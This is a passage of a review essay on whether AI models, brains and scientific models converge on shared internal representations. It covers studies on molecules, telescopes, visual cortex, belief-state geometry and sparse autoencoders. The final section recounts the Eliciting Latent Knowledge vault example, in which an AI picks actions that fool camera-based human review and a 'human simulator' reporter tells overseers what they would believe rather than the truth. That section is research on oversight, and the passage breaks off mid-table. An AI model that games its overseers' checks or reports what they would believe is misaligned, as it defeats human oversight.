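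The lack of agreement on finer details can't refute (b) either, because the networks may not yet have found the best abstractions, or the captions may leave out information the networks would need to find them. A better test would compare learners whose senses and data differ much more, and see whether the same categories still appear. Comparisons of networks with brains, and between scientific models trained on physical measurements, partly do this.

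## Learners with different senses and data: brains, people and scientific models

If the best abstraction depends on the observer, agreement should fall as observers become less alike. Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026) make this prediction for brains and neural networks in *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*. They argue that a system represents whatever its senses, goals and resources make worth representing. Bees, for example, see ultraviolet patterns on flowers that people can't see, and a mantis shrimp has sixteen types of photoreceptor where people have three. On this view, two systems agree where their senses, goals and resources overlap, and differ systematically elsewhere. If all capable systems were instead approaching one best model of the world, their remaining differences should mostly be errors particular to each system.

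Bosch and colleagues don't rule out universal representations. For example, sight, touch, whiskers and echolocation can all reveal a solid obstacle. But the researchers point out that most comparisons use networks trained on pictures people took, for tasks people set. Comparisons with scientific models, brains and human judgements vary the data and tasks more.

### Molecules, materials and proteins

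A chemist can write a molecule as a string of characters that lists its atoms and bonds, or record where each atom is in space. Models that take different formats have, in effect, different senses for the same molecule. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared 59 models that take strings, atomic positions, protein sequences, protein structures or ordinary text.

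For small molecules, some pairs of models, one reading molecules as strings and the other reading atomic positions, agreed more than any vision and language models had in earlier work. For proteins, sequence models and structure models agreed nearly twice as strongly as the best of these pairs. Shared information can explain both results. The small molecules were all close to their lowest-energy shapes, so their bonds nearly determined the positions of their atoms. Similarly, a protein's sequence largely determines how it folds.

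The more accurately a model predicted the energies of materials, the more its representation resembled that of the most accurate model, UMA Medium. Edamadaka and colleagues take this as a sign that the models are learning a common representation of physical reality. Shared training data could also produce this trend. The test materials came from a collection that UMA and many of the other models had trained on, which would make those models both more accurate and more like UMA. Shared data can't fully explain the trend, because it also appeared among models that had the same design and training data but different sizes. Still, on familiar materials, models with the same training data and different designs agreed more than models with the same design and different data.

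The pattern changed when the researchers used large molecules unlike anything in most of the models' training data. Nearly all the models predicted these badly. Their representations matched less closely on which molecules were nearest neighbours but became more alike overall, and the similarities between models now followed their design instead of their training data. Edamadaka and colleagues conclude that the models' representations were based on nearly the same incomplete information. High agreement can therefore be a sign of shared ignorance, as when two people who know nothing about wine sort a cellar in the same way because both can only go by colour.

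One model, MACE-OFF, was accurate on small molecules, but its representations had little in common with those of the other accurate models. Edamadaka and colleagues think it found a solution that works only within a narrow range of chemistry, noting that it did much worse than one competing model on a broader test. They may be right, but they also treat agreement with other good models as a mark of quality, which would count any good but unusual abstraction as a defect. MACE-OFF could equally be an example of claim (a) without (b), with a representation that suits its own task.

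All of these models learned from data that people had shaped in some way. Most of the position models learned from energies calculated with density functional theory, a standard approximation to quantum mechanics. Models that learn from the same approximation can also share its errors.

### The same galaxies through different telescopes

Telescopes differ in what they can detect, much as animals do. *The Platonic Universe* (Borrell, Dillmann and colleagues, 2025) used galaxies that several instruments had observed. Hyper Suprime-Cam photographs them in visible light from the ground, the James Webb Space Telescope does so in infrared from space, and DESI splits their light into a spectrum. The matched samples ranged from 1,670 galaxies for the Webb telescope to 102,000 for a second ground-based survey. The study used eleven families of models, only two of which had trained mainly on astronomical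 data. Most of the others had learned from everyday photographs.

Borrell and colleagues also fitted linear probes, which are weighted sums of the numbers in a representation, to predict each galaxy's mass in stars, its rate of star formation relative to that mass, and its redshift (the stretching of its light, which indicates its distance). Models whose probes worked better also gave each galaxy more of the same neighbours when the instrument changed. This held even between photographs and spectra, which have almost no surface features in common, so the overlap probably comes from the galaxies themselves. This result fits Wentworth's expectation that different instruments should reveal some of the same structure. As in the comparisons of vision and language models, the trend appeared in neighbour overlap (mKNN) and was mostly absent from CKA.

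The DINOv3 family was an exception. Its smaller networks had learned by imitating a very large one. The larger of these agreed more with that teacher and less with the other families, although their probes worked as well or better. Borrell and colleagues left DINOv3 out of their remaining tests, so the later correlations describe only models that fit the hypothesis better. Neighbour overlap rose with model size in 60 of 96 comparisons across all the families, and in 51 of 69 when DINOv3 was excluded.

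Duraphe, Kannappan and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Geometry Is Not Shared Physics*, asked whether such agreement lets a scientist carry a measurement from one instrument to another. They tested 36 models and found some layer where neighbours matched more often than chance in all 139 comparisons between instruments. This largely held after they removed the effects of brightness, colour and redshift. Larger models did not agree more once the researchers controlled for design and width.

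They then fitted a probe to predict redshift from a network's representations of pictures from one survey, and applied it unchanged to the same network's representations of pictures from another. They scored the predictions by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always guessing the average and negative for anything worse. When the probe was fitted and tested on the same survey, the mean R² was 0.503. When it was transferred between Hyper Suprime-Cam and a Webb survey, R² was negative for every network, with a median of −1.43.

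A probe relies on a fixed direction in a network's representation, much like the instruction "go towards the top of the page" on a map. If a second map of the same town is upside down, the instruction leads to a different place, even though both maps show the same houses next to each other. The probe's failure shows that the network uses different directions for redshift when the instrument changes, but it might still be possible to translate between them. The result is therefore stronger evidence against a shared format than against shared information. Only the pictures changed in this test, and the same network processed both sets.

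Astronomers' choices shape these data too. They decide which wavelengths to record and how faint an object to include, and their software corrects for the atmosphere and the detector. In the study by Borrell and colleagues, the probe directions for mass and redshift were similar to each other across the models, as though distant galaxies were heavier. This is mainly because a telescope can detect a very distant galaxy only if it is bright, and bright galaxies tend to be massive. Like photographers who publish pictures of dogs at sunset, telescopes with similar limits can create a pattern that every learner finds.

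### Vision networks and visual cortex

Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, compared vision networks with eight people who had looked at the same 872 photographs during functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through changes in the blood. They divided the networks' representations into more than 200,000 dimensions. They gave each dimension one score for how well the activity of other networks predicts it and another for how well the activity of human visual cortex does.

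Most dimensions were near zero on both scores, so they were peculiar to one network, but a few were high on both. The rank correlation between the two scores was 0.61 among networks that differed only in their random starting weights, 0.65 among networks with different designs and 0.68 among networks with different tasks. Part of this correlation arises because widely shared dimensions also tend to be the strongest, and controlling for strength reduced it to between 0.29 and 0.40. When Chen and Bonner kept only the five or ten most widely shared dimensions of each network, its similarity to the brain hardly fell and often rose slightly. Untrained networks also shared some dimensions, but these resembled the brain much less.

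People seem to share far more with one another. *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* reports that individuals share visual dimensions across nearly four orders of magnitude, well beyond the few strongest. The methods differ too much for an exact comparison, but an observer-dependent view predicts a difference in this direction.

In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) used 22,248 pictures of objects to describe each of 162 vision models by 50 dimensions. They then scored how consistently each dimension reappeared in the other models. The highest score was 0.54, whereas repeated analyses of a single model typically gave 0.84. Volunteers looked at the pictures that scored highest on a sample of the dimensions. They could make no sense of 78% of the least universal dimensions, compared with 4% of the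 most universal ones, which mostly grouped objects by kind, such as animals or food.

Models with more universal dimensions also better predicted the activity of neurons in the visual cortex of two macaques, with a correlation of 0.74. Macaques don't learn human names for objects, so language alone can't explain the match. But their eyes and brains are much like ours, and the pictures showed everyday human objects.

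Mahner and colleagues conclude that no single aspect of design, task or training data accounts for universality. But some of their comparisons were small, with as few as six models on each side, and the clearest differences appeared where tasks or data diverged most. Among networks with the same design and training images, those trained to classify objects or scenes had the most universal dimensions, and one trained to remove noise from pictures had the fewest. In a separate set of four networks that differed only in their training images, the one trained only on faces scored 0.056, while those trained on varied objects scored above 0.10. "Universal" here means common among these 162 models, and they acknowledge that most such models exist because people find their tasks useful.

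### Language models and the brain

Language models have no eyes or ears. In *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (October 2025), López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues reviewed 25 fMRI studies that compared human brains with language models and with models that handle speech or pictures. In 22 of the studies, researchers gave a person and a model the same material, often a story, then looked for weighted sums of the model's activations that would predict the person's brain activity.

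The review's evidence on scale is mixed. Richard Antonello and colleagues found that each doubling of model size improves predictions by about the same amount. But a larger model also puts more numbers into the weighted sum. When Yi-Chien Lin and colleagues controlled for this by comparing trained models with untrained ones of the same size, the advantage of larger models shrank or reversed. Another study found that a model trained on 100 million words, a realistic amount for a developing child, matched the brain almost as well as models trained on billions. López-Cardona and colleagues count the evidence on scale as support for convergence overall, but it seems weaker than that because the controlled comparison removes much of the effect.

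A more consistent finding is that the middle layers of most text models match the brain best. López-Cardona and colleagues suggest that these layers hold the most general information, while the last ones specialize in the training task. If so, a model's representations resemble a person's least where they are most specialized for that task. Speech models are a partial exception. In Whisper, which transcribes speech, the match rises steadily through the layers that process the sound.

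Adding another sense usually helps models predict brain activity, but not in every region. In one study, models that combined several kinds of input predicted activity in language and social regions better than models with only one, but they had no advantage in visual regions.

Bosch and colleagues warn that fitting a weighted sum can hide differences, because the fit can pick out whatever the two systems have in common and ignore the rest. A good brain score therefore shows that the model contains information related to brain activity, which is weaker evidence than showing that the model and the brain share a set of concepts. The astronomy probes failed to transfer, but they were tested without this kind of fitting.

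### Which one is the odd one out?

Psychologists can also compare people and models by their choices. In a common test, a person or model is given three objects and picks the one least like the others. In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025) used 4.7 million such choices by people among 1,854 objects. They derived another 20 million from VGG-16, a network that classifies photographs, and looked for the fewest properties that would explain each set of choices.

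The two sets were almost the same size, 68 dimensions for people and 70 for the network, but they differed in content. People relied mainly on what things are, for example whether they are food or tools. The network relied much more on appearance, such as being round, green or stringy, and four other networks showed the same bias. This bias is compatible with the 2026 study's finding that the most universal dimensions concern kinds of object, because that study also found that the dimensions peculiar to one model contribute just as much to its similarity judgements as the universal ones. Networks can therefore share human-like groupings and still give equal weight to features that people largely ignore.

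People also disagree with each other, which limits how well any model can predict their choices. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) puts the limit at about 68%, where chance is 33%, and the language model it tested, LLaMA3-70B, scored below it. In the study of 162 vision models, the more universal half of each model's dimensions predicted 42% of human choices and the less universal half 37%. The more universal half covered only about a quarter of the distance between chance and the human limit.

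Du and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, compared people's choices with those of ChatGPT-3.5, which had only text, and Gemini Pro Vision, which also takes images. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* reports that 66 dimensions were enough to describe each set of choices, and that the models' dimensions corresponded well with people's and with activity in brain regions that respond to faces and places. According to Xinhua (2025), models that handle both images and text matched human choices better than other models did.

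In the most direct test of missing senses, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) compared people's ratings of about 4,442 words with those of language models (*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*). The models came close to people on features such as emotion, but not on features that depend on the senses or bodily movement. An earlier paper, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), found that GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 and linked the gain to GPT-4's training on images. The gain extended to touch, which pictures convey only indirectly. But the two models differ in more than access to images, so vision may not explain the whole gain.

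### Compression and detail in categories

Goals could affect how learners form categories as well as which features they notice. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) took 1,049 words in 34 categories from classic 1970s experiments in which people had judged how typical each item was of its category. They grouped these words by their positions in the representations of more than 40 language models.

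The models' groups resembled the human categories, with a typical score of about 0.55 at the best layer, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. The models matched human judgments of typicality much less well. People consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, but in most models, the closeness of words like "robin" and "penguin" to "bird" had a correlation below 0.2 with human ratings. The kind of model mattered more than its size. BERT-large, which has 340 million parameters and learned to fill in missing words, scored 0.60 on categories and matched or beat next-word predictors a hundred times larger.

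Shani and colleagues also conclude that language models compress more efficiently than people, who keep richer detail. They score a set of categories by adding the information that the categories carry about individual items to the spread within each category:

L = I(items; categories) + β × (average squared distance from an item to the centre of its category).

Lower scores are better, and with β = 1 the models' groups always score lower than the human categories. However, the distances come from the model's own representation, and k-means, the method that formed the groups, is designed to minimize such distances.

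Suppose a model places four animals along a line, with robin at 0, bat at 1, penguin at 4 and whale at 5. It groups them into fliers and swimmers, while people group them into birds and mammals. Each division carries 1 bit of information, so at β = 1 the model's groups score 1 + 0.25 = 1.25 and the human groups score 1 + 4 = 5, where lower is better. If a person's mental line instead has robin at 0, penguin at 1, bat at 4 and whale at 5, the scores swap. The comparison shows that people don't use the model's distances, but it can't show that they compress less efficiently when measured by their own distances.

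The results on category boundaries and typicality don't depend on this score. They match the pattern in vision and language models, which agree more on broad groups than on the order of items within them.

### Where agreement falls

None of these comparisons changed everything about the observer:

| Comparison | What differed | What stayed much the same |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific models (Edamadaka and colleagues) | Input format, design and training data | The molecules and materials, and human methods of describing them |
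| Telescopes (Borrell and colleagues; Duraphe and colleagues) | Instruments and, in some tests, network design | The galaxies, and everyday photographs as the main training data |
| Visual cortex (Chen and Bonner; Mahner and colleagues, 2026) | Brain or network, design and task | Photographs of everyday scenes and objects |
| Language and the brain (López-Cardona and colleagues) | Brain or network, senses and goals | Human language, stories and films |
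| Object choices (Mahner and colleagues, 2025) | Brain or network, experience and goals | The kinds of object, and the odd-one-out task |
| Word ratings (Xu and colleagues) | Senses and bodies | Human vocabulary |
| Categories (Shani and colleagues) | Experience, goals and design | English words for familiar things |

The studies use different measures, so their scores can't be compared directly. Comparisons within a study are more reliable, and several show that agreement falls as observers' senses or data differ more. Language models fall short of people on features of words that depend on having a body, and a network trained only on faces has less in common with other networks.

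The results for small molecules show that different senses need not reduce agreement if they carry nearly the same information, which fits what Huh and colleagues suggested about pictures and captions. For the unfamiliar molecules, however, overall agreement rose as the models captured less about them.

The evidence favours a common core of broad categories, with details that depend on the observer. We can't tell from it how far that core extends beyond people, because people chose the photographs, wrote the texts, built the telescopes and decided which molecules to simulate. The macaques come closest to an independent observer, but they are related to us. Bosch and colleagues suggest looking further from humans, to other species and to senses such as smell and echolocation.

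## Experiments that change the world, the training or the representation

Existing networks, brains and people differ in data, design and goals, so it is hard to tell what causes their agreement. Experimenters can change one thing at a time: the world a network learns from, the way it learns, or the numbers inside it after training. These experiments can help show what information a network encodes, how it arranges that information, and whether it uses it. Two networks may encode the same information but arrange it differently, and either may encode information it doesn't use.

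### Beliefs about a hidden state

Nobody knows the true process behind ordinary text, so *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) trained networks on data from hidden Markov models, which move at random between hidden states and emit a symbol at each step.

One of these, Mess3, has three states, A, B and C. At each step it stays in the same state with a probability of 90%, or moves to either of the other two with a probability of 5% each. It then emits a letter, which matches its new state 85% of the time and is each of the other two letters 7.5% of the time. An observer who knows these rules but sees only the letters can use Bayes's rule to work out how likely each state is. These probabilities are the observer's belief state:

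| Letters seen so far | State A | State B | State C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| A | 85% | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| A, A | 97% | 1% | 1% |
| A, B | 36% | 59% | 5% |
| A, A, B | 54% | 42% | 4% |

The fourth row follows from the second. Before the next letter arrives, the process may have moved, which changes the probabilities to about 77%, 11% and 11%. The three states emit a B with probabilities of 7.5%, 85% and 7.5%. Multiplying the two sets of probabilities gives 5.8%, 9.7% and 0.9%, and rescaling these to add up to 100% gives the belief state in the fourth row. The last row also ends in B, but the two earlier As still make state A the most likely.

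Because the three probabilities add up to 1, each belief state is a point in a triangle whose corners stand for certainty. Seeing an A maps the triangle onto a smaller, distorted triangle pulled towards corner A, and the other letters do the same for their own corners. One letter leads to three possible points, two letters to nine and three letters to 27. Continuing this process produces a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales.

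Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, to predict the next letter. The training data did not include the states. They recorded the 64 numbers in the network's final layer for every possible sequence of up to ten letters, and used linear regression to look for the belief states. They found a plane in the 64-dimensional space on which the sequences formed the predicted fractal. The pattern emerged gradually during training. When the researchers shuffled the belief states among the sequences, the regression put every point near the centre of the triangle, so the method does not produce fractals from just any data.

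A second process emits two random bits and then a third bit that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 otherwise. The first bit doesn't help an observer predict the second, but the observer has to remember it to predict the third. The transformer kept such distinctions even when they didn't affect the next-bit prediction. Distances between its representations matched distances between belief states with an R² of 0.95, against 0.31 for distances between next-bit predictions. The whole pattern appeared only when the researchers combined all the layers.

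These results concern what the network encodes and how. The 2024 experiments did not test whether the network uses its belief states. Someone has built a transformer by hand that solves the three-bit task perfectly without encoding the belief states linearly, so the task does not require a linear encoding.

They do show that a learner can find structure that is never labelled in its training. But infinitely many hidden Markov models can generate the same stream of symbols, so a learner can't tell from the stream which one a programmer wrote. Shai and colleagues argue that the network's beliefs are about the states of a minimal model, and that in the long run these belief states correspond to causal states. *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* (2025) likewise found that trained networks linearly represent minimal belief geometries, which emerge as prediction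 improves. This is good evidence that learners can converge on the best summary of a given stream, but it doesn't support claim (b), because an observer with other sensors would receive a different stream.

### Worlds made of parts

People divide the world into objects they can think about separately. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, asked whether transformers do this too. They ran five independent processes, each with a three-dimensional hidden state, and merged the five outputs into a single token from a vocabulary of 432. Nothing in the data showed that a token such as 347 stood for five separate outputs.

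A network tracking five processes with three hidden states each could represent one probability distribution over every combination of states, which takes 3^5 − 1 = 242 dimensions. It could instead represent a separate distribution for each process, which takes 5 × (3 − 1) = 10 dimensions and loses no information if the processes are independent. The transformer's activations settled into about 11 dimensions, with each process in its own plane, nearly perpendicular to the others.

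The researchers then replaced some tokens with random ones. An observer who can't tell which tokens are genuine has to treat the five clues in each token as all good or all worthless. This links the observer's beliefs about the five processes, so tracking each process separately loses information. The transformers still began with about ten dimensions at every noise level. They stayed close to ten when there was little noise, but with more noise they later used extra dimensions and predicted better. Recurrent networks, which read one token at a time and carry a running memory, showed a similar but less clear preference.

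This experiment is mainly about how networks encode information, and it complicates the argument from convergence. When the world has separate parts, the networks find them. But they also start by dividing a world whose parts are not quite separate, which makes them less accurate. Two transformers could therefore agree on a set of parts because both are biased toward simple divisions.

### Belief states in language models

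In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) looked for belief states in six ordinary language models with up to 9 billion parameters, without training them further. They prompted each model with 20,000 letters generated by a hidden Markov model, and did this for 40 different hidden Markov models. They had designed 30 of these for the study, so those 30 are unlikely to have appeared in the language models' training data.

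Linear regression recovered the correct belief states from the models' activations, with a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99 for every combination of model and process. The models' answers only partly reflected this information. For most processes, Qwen3.5-9B predicted about as accurately as a simple method that uses only the last few letters, although its activations contained enough information to do better.

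Balcells and colleagues also tested whether the models use the belief states. They changed the activations over the last ten letters of the prompt to encode the beliefs that a different history would have produced. The models' predictions moved towards those that fitted the inserted beliefs. Inserting random beliefs did not have this effect. But a belief state includes the probabilities of the next letter, and that part alone could have changed the predictions. Whether the models use the rest of the belief state to predict later letters remains unresolved.

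The evidence from natural text is much more limited. In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched the language model Gemma-2-9B for groups of features that form a triangle or a similar shape with more corners. Such a shape could arise without encoding a mixture of beliefs if each feature covered its own region. Levinson therefore checked whether a point's position in the shape predicted the next token better than the best single feature. Five of 13 candidates passed at least one version of this test, and none of three randomly assembled groups did.

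Only one of the five also had support from an intervention. Its corners seemed to represent the third, first and second person, as in "she", "I" and "you". Pushing the activations towards a corner produced text of the intended kind with a score of 0.42, but one of the random groups scored 0.36. The second-person corner was also hard to recognize, even in unaltered text. Levinson calls the findings preliminary.

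### Does learning to predict make world models alike?

A world model predicts how a scene will change after an action, such as where a block will end up if a robot pushes it. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, proposed that learning to predict the same environment makes such models converge. Each of their models had a fixed vision network, which turned pictures into numbers, and a trainable predictor. The vision networks included four sizes of DINOv2, as well as SigLIP, which learned from captioned pictures, and MAE, which learned to fill in missing parts of pictures. The only one that wasn't a transformer was ResNet, an older design that scans a picture with small filters.

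The researchers trained the predictors on five simulated tasks and compared them with the smallest DINOv2 model by mutual nearest-neighbour overlap. Over ten rounds of training, the SigLIP and MAE predictors became more similar to the DINOv2 model on most tasks, while the ResNet predictor stayed quite different from it.

The predictors' later agreement was not simply inherited from the vision networks, which were already somewhat alike. The predictors usually overlapped less with each other after one round than the vision networks had, and their overlap then often rose again by the tenth. In several cases the predictors became more like each other while becoming less like their own vision networks.

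This shows that the predictors' encoding converged during training, but not that prediction caused it. Li and colleagues varied the vision network but not the objective, so they can't separate the effect of learning to predict from the effect of training similar networks on the same scenes. Agreement did not keep rising in longer runs of up to 50 rounds.

The ResNet result fits the hypothesis poorly. In the maze task, ResNet's model reached the goal in 76% of trials, slightly more often than the three larger DINOv2 models (72–74%), but its representation still looked different. For this task at least, a learner could do about as well without sharing the others' geometry. On most tasks ResNet's model planned worse than the others, so there the difference could be because it had not learned enough to converge.

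### The same network, different features

Researchers also differ in how they divide up what a network has learned. Some hope that the features a sparse autoencoder learns are the single correct list of the network's concepts.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, changing only their random starting weights. They paired the features of two autoencoders as well as possible and counted a pair as shared if they had nearly the same direction, both when reading from the network and when writing back to it. On the small language model Pythia 160M, 42% of the features were shared. On Llama 3 8B, with an autoencoder of 131,000 features, only 30% were.

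More training increased the overlap between runs, and longer lists of features reduced it. An older type of autoencoder gave more consistent results. Many of the unshared features still had clear meanings, so each run missed some concepts that another run found. Even with nine autoencoders, about 35% of the features in any one appeared in none of the others. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder's list of features is a useful way of dividing up the activations, not a complete inventory of the features the model uses.

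In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on the language model GPT-2. About half of the features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about a tenth reappeared in at most 5%. The unstable features tended to respond to superficial patterns such as punctuation or fragments of words. Removing stable features damaged GPT-2's predictions much more than removing unstable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features.

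The unstable features also lay in much the same region of the activation space each time. Similarly, a person can describe any position in a field by its distance north and east, or by its distance north-east and north-west. The two descriptions share no direction but cover the same field. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this effect with artificial data containing 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The autoencoders found the other 80 in almost every run. They also recovered the plane, but divided it differently each time.

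These results concern how researchers describe an encoding. They don't show that two models have different concepts, because the language model was the same in every run. The stable half of the features is evidence that the encoding has some preferred directions. For the rest, only the region may be an objective feature of the network, while the list of concepts depends on the random start. The plausibility of a list also doesn't show whether it is objective. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the procedure on an untrained GPT-2, most of the stable features disappeared, but automatic explanations of the remaining features could still score well.

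### Two networks that draw the same skull

Two networks can also behave identically but compute their results in different ways. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) takes an example from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing the ones they liked. A small neural network generated each picture by turning the position of every pixel into a colour, and the site randomly changed the chosen networks to produce the next generation. One series of these choices led to a picture of a skull.

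Kumar and colleagues trained a second network with the same layout to draw that skull. They used gradient descent, the standard method, which makes many small adjustments that reduce the error. Each network's only input is a pixel's position, so its picture shows its output for every possible input. The two pictures look the same, so the networks give the same outputs.

The two networks are very different inside. The Picbreeder network forms symmetrical patterns in its early layers and uses them for both sides of the face. Changing a single connection can open the mouth or make the skull wink. The trained network's patterns are patchy and become symmetrical only in the last layer, and changing any one connection distorts the picture. Kumar and colleagues call its representation fractured, because it stores one regularity in several pieces, and entangled, because changing one feature disturbs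 others.

The patchwork might be an artifact of looking at single neurons, and the network might look orderly in different coordinates. To check, the researchers looked at the main directions in which the neurons' activity varied together. They also changed all the connections at once in random directions. The trained network still looked disorganized, and the Picbreeder skull still changed in meaningful ways.

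This experiment shows that networks can behave identically but encode information differently. It is weaker evidence about which encoding is natural, because Picbreeder's visitors kept pictures whose variations appealed to them, so the tidy network may partly reflect human taste. The evidence that large language models also have fractured encodings is mostly indirect. In one example, GPT-3, a model from 2020, added up pencils, pens and erasers correctly in all three trials, but got the total wrong every time for chickens, ducks and geese.

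Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, found that the difference matters when a network has to learn something new. In one experiment, they compared ordinary trained networks with hand-built ones that computed y = |x|, a V-shaped graph, using a single mechanism for both arms. They repeatedly retrained each network to change the slope of the right arm and then change it back. The hand-built networks preserved the left arm much better, but retraining could still break their single mechanism if the new slope was too different from the old one.

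Lehman and Stanley also point out that the same data can usually support several unified representations. Someone who sees y = |x| only between −1 and 1 could take it for a single V or for one tooth of an endless zigzag. Both are simple and fit the data perfectly, but the V makes it easy to change the slope, while the zigzag may make it easy to change the spacing of the teeth. Which is better depends on what the learner will need to do next, and there may be no single best one. This directly challenges (b), since even requiring concepts to be simple and well organized may not pick out one set.

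Differences in training data and method may explain the apparent conflict between the skull experiment and Shai and colleagues' 2026 transformers, which separated five processes without help. The transformers learned from many combinations of the five processes, which makes it worthwhile to treat each one separately, while the skull network had only one picture to learn. Shai and colleagues also measured how the activations were arranged, whereas Kumar and colleagues mainly studied what happens when the connections change. A network could keep its activations in tidy planes and still compute them redundantly.

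### Joining and translating networks

Researchers can test whether two networks' representations are compatible by stitching the networks together. They run an input through the early layers of one network, convert the result with a small trained adapter, and pass it to the later layers of the other. Li and colleagues did this with their six-layer world-model predictors, cutting each in half and keeping all the original layers frozen. The table shows how often the combined models reached the goal in two tasks:

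| First three layers | Last three layers | Maze | Wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | SigLIP | 90% | 62% |
| SigLIP | DINOv2 | 76% | 64% |
| DINOv2 | MAE | 84% | 42% |
| SigLIP | MAE | 88% | 50% |
| MAE | DINOv2 | 74% | 2% |
| MAE | SigLIP | 72% | 0% |

Before stitching, the DINOv2 and SigLIP models both reached the goal in every maze trial, and in 90% and 86% of the wall trials respectively. The combined models therefore kept most of this ability in the maze but less in the wall task. Li and colleagues also report a "retention" score, which divides the combined model's success rate by the product of the two original rates. This score is generous, because two models that each succeed half the time would get a perfect score if their combination succeeded a quarter of the time.

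Successful stitching shows that one network's later layers can use what another's early layers encode, which a similarity score cannot show. A failure is harder to interpret. Li and colleagues suggest that MAE's early layers lack information needed for the wall task. But the complete MAE model succeeded in around 60% of wall trials, and its later layers got all their information through the first three, so the early layers must contain enough information to do fairly well. More likely, the adapter could not convert that information into a form the other networks' later layers could use.

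The adapter in a stitching experiment learns from scenes that both networks process. In 2025, Rishi Jha and three colleagues showed in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* that translation between models can work without such paired examples. Their method, vec2vec, starts with one model's embeddings, which are its representations of whole texts, and a second model's embeddings of different texts. It learns to translate the first model's embeddings so that the results resemble the second model's, and so that translating them back roughly recovers the originals. For some pairs of models, the translated embeddings had a cosine similarity of up to 0.92 with the correct ones, where 1 means the same direction.

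This would be impossible if the two collections had no shape in common. An astronomer can line up two unlabelled star charts, even if one is upside down, because the stars form the same distinctive pattern on both. So the result is strong evidence that text models encode similar relations among texts in different formats. But the translator can bend and stretch the space as well as rotate it, so the distances need not match. The models had learned from similar kinds of human writing, so Stakenborg's objection about human-made data applies here too.

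### Information that models share but may not use

*Convergence Without Understanding* tested whether information that language models share affects their answers. The researchers gave 14 models, with between 1.5 and 14 billion parameters, 800 questions on mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions. For each model, they trained a simple classifier to predict from the model's activations whether the model would answer correctly, then applied the classifier to a different model.

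The transferred classifiers were right 66% of the time, compared with 55% when the labels were shuffled. Always guessing the more common outcome gave 62.9%, so the real gain was only about three percentage points. The researchers next removed from each model's activations the directions that best predicted correctness. This changed 1.5% of the predictions in a test that used only the five questions all 14 models had answered correctly. With the 224 questions that at least ten models had answered correctly, it changed 5.5%.

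The paper concludes that the models share information about correctness but barely use it. That may be true, but it doesn't show that they make little use of shared representations in general. The classifier detects signs that a model will be right, which could be little more than signs that a question is easy. A pupil who could no longer tell how hard the questions were could still give the same answers. Changing something the answer depends on would be more informative, as when Balcells and colleagues inserted different beliefs and the predictions changed to match.

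The same study found that the models were much more alike before the point where correctness became readable (CKA of 0.875) than after it (0.274). This suggests that they encode questions similarly but prepare their answers differently. They were also more alike on questions that most of them got wrong (0.897) than on questions that most got right (0.830). Similarly, the scientific models became more alike overall on unfamiliar molecules that they predicted badly. Chance can inflate raw CKA scores, but neighbour overlap showed the same difference between hard and easy questions.

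Mathematics was the exception, with a CKA of 0.89 on easy problems and 0.76 on hard ones. The researchers argue that arithmetic can be done correctly in only a few ways, so models that succeed have to work alike, while questions about science or common sense can be answered correctly in many ways. They arrived at this explanation after seeing the results, and propose testing it on other tasks with few correct methods, such as formal logic.

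## What this means for finding human concepts inside an AI

Ontology identification is the task of matching an AI system's internal model to human concepts. It requires only that this one system has the relevant concepts, in a form that its users can find and rely on. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) use the example of a diamond in a vault to explain what can go wrong.

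### A diamond and a camera

An AI system guards the diamond by operating the vault's doors, alarms and other machinery. Its predictor uses the camera's footage so far to predict what the camera would show if the system took a given sequence of actions. The system looks for a sequence whose predicted video people would approve of, and carries it out. Many sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow, so people can judge only the video. A sequence that lets a thief swap the diamond for a convincing fake therefore looks as good as one that keeps the diamond safe.

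To predict the video correctly, the predictor must infer that the swap will happen, but its model may represent the swap in unfamiliar terms. Suppose it models the vault as a collection of particles, while its users think of the diamond as one object that is either in the room or not. Someone then has to specify which arrangements of particles count as "the diamond is in the room", and a one-carat diamond alone contains about 10^22 carbon atoms. A rule that only counts carbon atoms in diamond crystals would still return "yes" after the thief had ground the stone to dust.

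Christiano and colleagues consider training a "reporter", an extra network that reads the predictor's internal activity and answers questions about it. People would train it on cases where they are sure what happened, and hope that it also answers correctly where they are not. But two very different reporters would do equally well in training. A direct translator works out where the diamond is from the predictor's model. A human simulator works out what a person who saw the video would believe. Asked whether the diamond is in the room, they would answer as follows:

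| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | A diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes the diamond in plain view | An empty pedestal | No | No |
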